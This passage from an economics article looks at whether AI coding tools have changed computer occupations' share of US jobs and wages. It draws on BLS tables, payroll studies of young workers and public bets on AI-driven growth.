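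Counting workers also avoids two gaps in the industry figures, because it fully includes programmers at banks and retailers and engineers who run imported servers. It still leaves out work that American firms send to programmers abroad.

### A gradual rise

The Bureau of Labor Statistics groups software developers, systems analysts and support staff with smaller mathematical professions such as actuaries and statisticians. In May 2014 the group had 3,834,180 jobs with a mean wage of $83,970, according to the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2015). The latest edition (2026) gives 5,260,110 jobs and a mean wage of $120,080 for May 2025.

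Computer workers received 5.0% of all wages in 2014 and 5.8% in 2025. These shares compare total pay, calculated as the number of jobs times the mean wage. In 2014, total pay was about $322 billion for computer workers and about $6.38 trillion for all occupations (135,128,260 jobs at $47,230). In 2025, the totals were $632 billion and $10.85 trillion.

The table adds a midpoint from the Department of Labor's *May 2019 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and the department's profile of the computer group.

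| | May 2014 | May 2019 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in computer occupations | 3,834,180 | 4,552,880 | 5,260,110 |
| Mean wage in computer occupations | $83,970 | $93,760 | $120,080 |
| Jobs in all occupations | 135,128,260 | 146,875,480 | 155,495,730 |
| Mean wage in all occupations | $47,230 | $53,490 | $69,770 |
| Computer share of jobs | 2.8% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Computer share of wages | 5.0% | 5.4% | 5.8% |

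Neither share jumped in the period when chatbots arrived. Computer workers' share of jobs rose by about 0.05 percentage points a year both before and after 2019. Their share of wages rose by about 0.08 points a year before 2019 and 0.06 points a year afterward.

All of the increase in computer workers' share of pay came from their larger share of jobs. The average computer worker earned 1.78 times the average wage in 2014 and 1.72 times in 2025. Competition for scarce programmers should have raised that ratio, although the surge in computer science graduates may have held it down.

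The growth also began long before the recent boom. The *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* lists 2,932,810 computer jobs. The 2002 estimates list 2,772,620, a fall of 5% as the dot-com boom collapsed. The number then grew by 2.7% a year from 2002 to 2014 and by 2.9% a year from 2014 to 2025.

In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), the economists David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers found that the share of US jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics had grown by more than 50% since 2010, mainly because of software and other computer work. That is a steeper rise than the 19% growth in the computer share of jobs in the table, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the economists started four years earlier and counted a wider group that includes engineers and scientists. In both cases, the growth was well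 under way before chatbots.

The 11-year comparison is approximate because the Bureau of Labor Statistics changed both its list of occupations and its estimation method. Mathematical occupations grew from 141,200 to 432,400 jobs, which accounts for about a fifth of the added jobs. More than half of the 2025 figure is data scientists, who had no category of their own in 2014. The bureau probably counted some of them elsewhere under the old list. The figures also exclude the self-employed, including freelance programmers.

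### When software writes software

Even a precise share would be hard to interpret, because AI can now do much of the programming. That could raise or lower the number of programmers, depending on how strongly demand responds to price. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) make this point about workers generally.

Suppose AI lets each programmer produce g times as much software, and the price of software falls to 1/g of its old level. Let e be the elasticity of demand, which is how strongly purchases respond to price. If e is constant, buyers want g^e times as much software. Since each programmer produces g times as much, the number of programmers is multiplied by g^e / g, or g^(e − 1).

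If AI made programmers four times as productive and the elasticity of demand for software were 1.2, firms would want 5.3 times as much software and 32% more programmers. With an elasticity of 0.8, they would want three times as much software and 24% fewer programmers. With an elasticity of 1, software output would quadruple and the number of programmers would not change. A flat share of jobs is therefore consistent both with AI that does very little and with AI that transforms software production.

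Something like this may already have happened among computer workers. The number of jobs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics classes as "computer programmers", who mostly write code to other people's specifications, fell from 530,730 in 2000 to 302,150 in 2014 and 92,230 in 2025. The number of software developers, who also design the programs, rose from about 1.07 million in 2014 to 1.69 million in 2025. Employers may have given programmers a new title, but better tools and cheaper programmers abroad could also have reduced the number of programmer jobs. Most of the fall happened too early for chatbots to have caused it.

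AI companies have gone furthest in handing over coding to AI. In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main products, up from low single digits before the company launched its coding tool in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's leaders put the share above 90% if scripts and experimental code are included.

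These percentages don't measure how much less labor it takes to write software. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but when the company polled 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated only about four times as much output. Staff may misjudge their own productivity, and Anthropic, which sells a coding model, probably uses it more than most employers do.

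The official wage tables end too early to show much of this change. The May 2025 edition came three months after Anthropic launched its coding tool. It also combines six survey rounds going back to November 2022, so a sudden change in hiring would take time to appear in full.

People outside computer occupations can now write programs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. On coding tasks, people from every major occupation succeeded nearly as often as software engineers, though they had chosen to try coding and may have picked easier tasks. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. If an accountant builds a program this way, the economy gains software, but the accountant's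 pay still counts as accounting.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI is replacing computer workers, the effect might appear first among new hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this effect in records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compared employment across age groups.

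Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, which is evidence against a general slump in the exposed occupations.

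The gap came from less hiring of young people, since the rate at which they left their jobs fell in both kinds of occupation. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, and employment was flat or rising in those where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Base pay barely changed.

An effect of this size would barely change computer workers' share of jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample. If that were also true of computer occupations, a 19% shortfall in this age group would lower total computer employment by less than 2%. Computer workers' share of all jobs would fall by less than 0.07 percentage points, little more than it normally grows in a year.

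But AI may not be the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, called the diagnosis "flawed". Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the fall, and they agree that exposed and less exposed jobs had diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. They answer that exposed jobs had returned to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022, so the later fall was more than a correction.

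Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Among firms with records back to 2018, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates cuts that difference to 9 points. In the larger set of firms with records from 2021, it falls from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates. But adjusting for education could hide a real effect of AI, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

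The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump in tech hiring can't explain all of it. This also means the gap isn't evidence about programmers in particular. National surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data, but US government administrative records show a similar pattern by age and industry.

For workers of all ages combined, AI's effect on employment looks small. Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% in the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses. They cited three 2025 studies that also found no broad decline in exposed jobs, by Chandar, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and by Gimbel and colleagues.

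### A bet on a normal economy

By 2026 a skeptic could treat a collapse in programmers' pay as a sign that AI had succeeded. In February the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet $5,000 that the US economy would remain "normal" for three years. He addressed the offer to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and expects AI to have large effects. Hanson had set a separate bet for each measure, but deBoer combined 17 conditions in one. The prediction site Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists them all, including these:

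| Measure | DeBoer loses if, by February 14, 2029, it is |
|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | above 18% |
| GDP after inflation | down more than 30% or up more than 35% |
| Growth in output per hour | above 8% in any year, or above 20% over three years |
| Jobs in any one BLS occupational category | down 50% or more |
| Jobs of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers combined | down more than 45% |
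| Median pay in computer occupations, after inflation | down more than 60% |

The pay condition is so loose that pay could halve without deBoer losing the bet. Median pay in computer occupations was $52.54 an hour in May 2025, and a 60% cut would bring it to $21.02, below the $24.51 median for all US workers. Pay may also be the wrong measure, since the gap among young workers has appeared in hiring and hardly at all in base pay.

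The condition on occupational categories is much riskier for him, because he didn't say what counts as a category. In these tables, the Bureau of Labor Statistics divides jobs into 22 major groups and about 830 detailed occupations. Some occupations are tiny, such as farm labor contractors, who numbered 950 in 2014 and 310 in 2025. If each of 830 occupations independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing half its jobs in three years, the chance of at least one doing so would be 56%. For 22 groups with the same odds, it would be about 2%. On the forum LessWrong, a user called zeshen sided with deBoer on every condition except this one.

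Critics also objected that deBoer would lose if any one of the 17 conditions failed. Even if each had a 97% chance of holding, independently of the rest, he would win only about 60% of the time. His chance would be better if the conditions tended to hold or fail together. Manifold's traders put his chance of winning at 60% in February 2026, and so did the economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*. Kling still rejected deBoer's skepticism, because he expected many or all of the limits to be broken within six or eight years.

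Other critics thought the limits too generous. GDP could grow by 10% a year for three years, far faster than in any recent US boom, and deBoer could still win. In a comment on Kling's post, a writer who appears to be deBoer said he had struggled to set limits that a catastrophe unrelated to AI would not breach. Unemployment reached about 15% during the pandemic, for example. Wide limits make him less likely to lose because of such an event, but they also allow him to win despite a great deal of disruption.

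Alexander did not accept the three-year term. According to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, on the blog precariatmusings, he replied that he expected human-level AI around the early 2030s and that its economic effects might take a few more years. He offered to make the same bet for 2036 instead. Nobody seems to have taken the original offer.

A simpler bet did find takers that August. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) has a single condition, that US GDP per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% within one year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that this will happen, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 that it won't. The break-even probability is 20%. The bettors measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession would not count.
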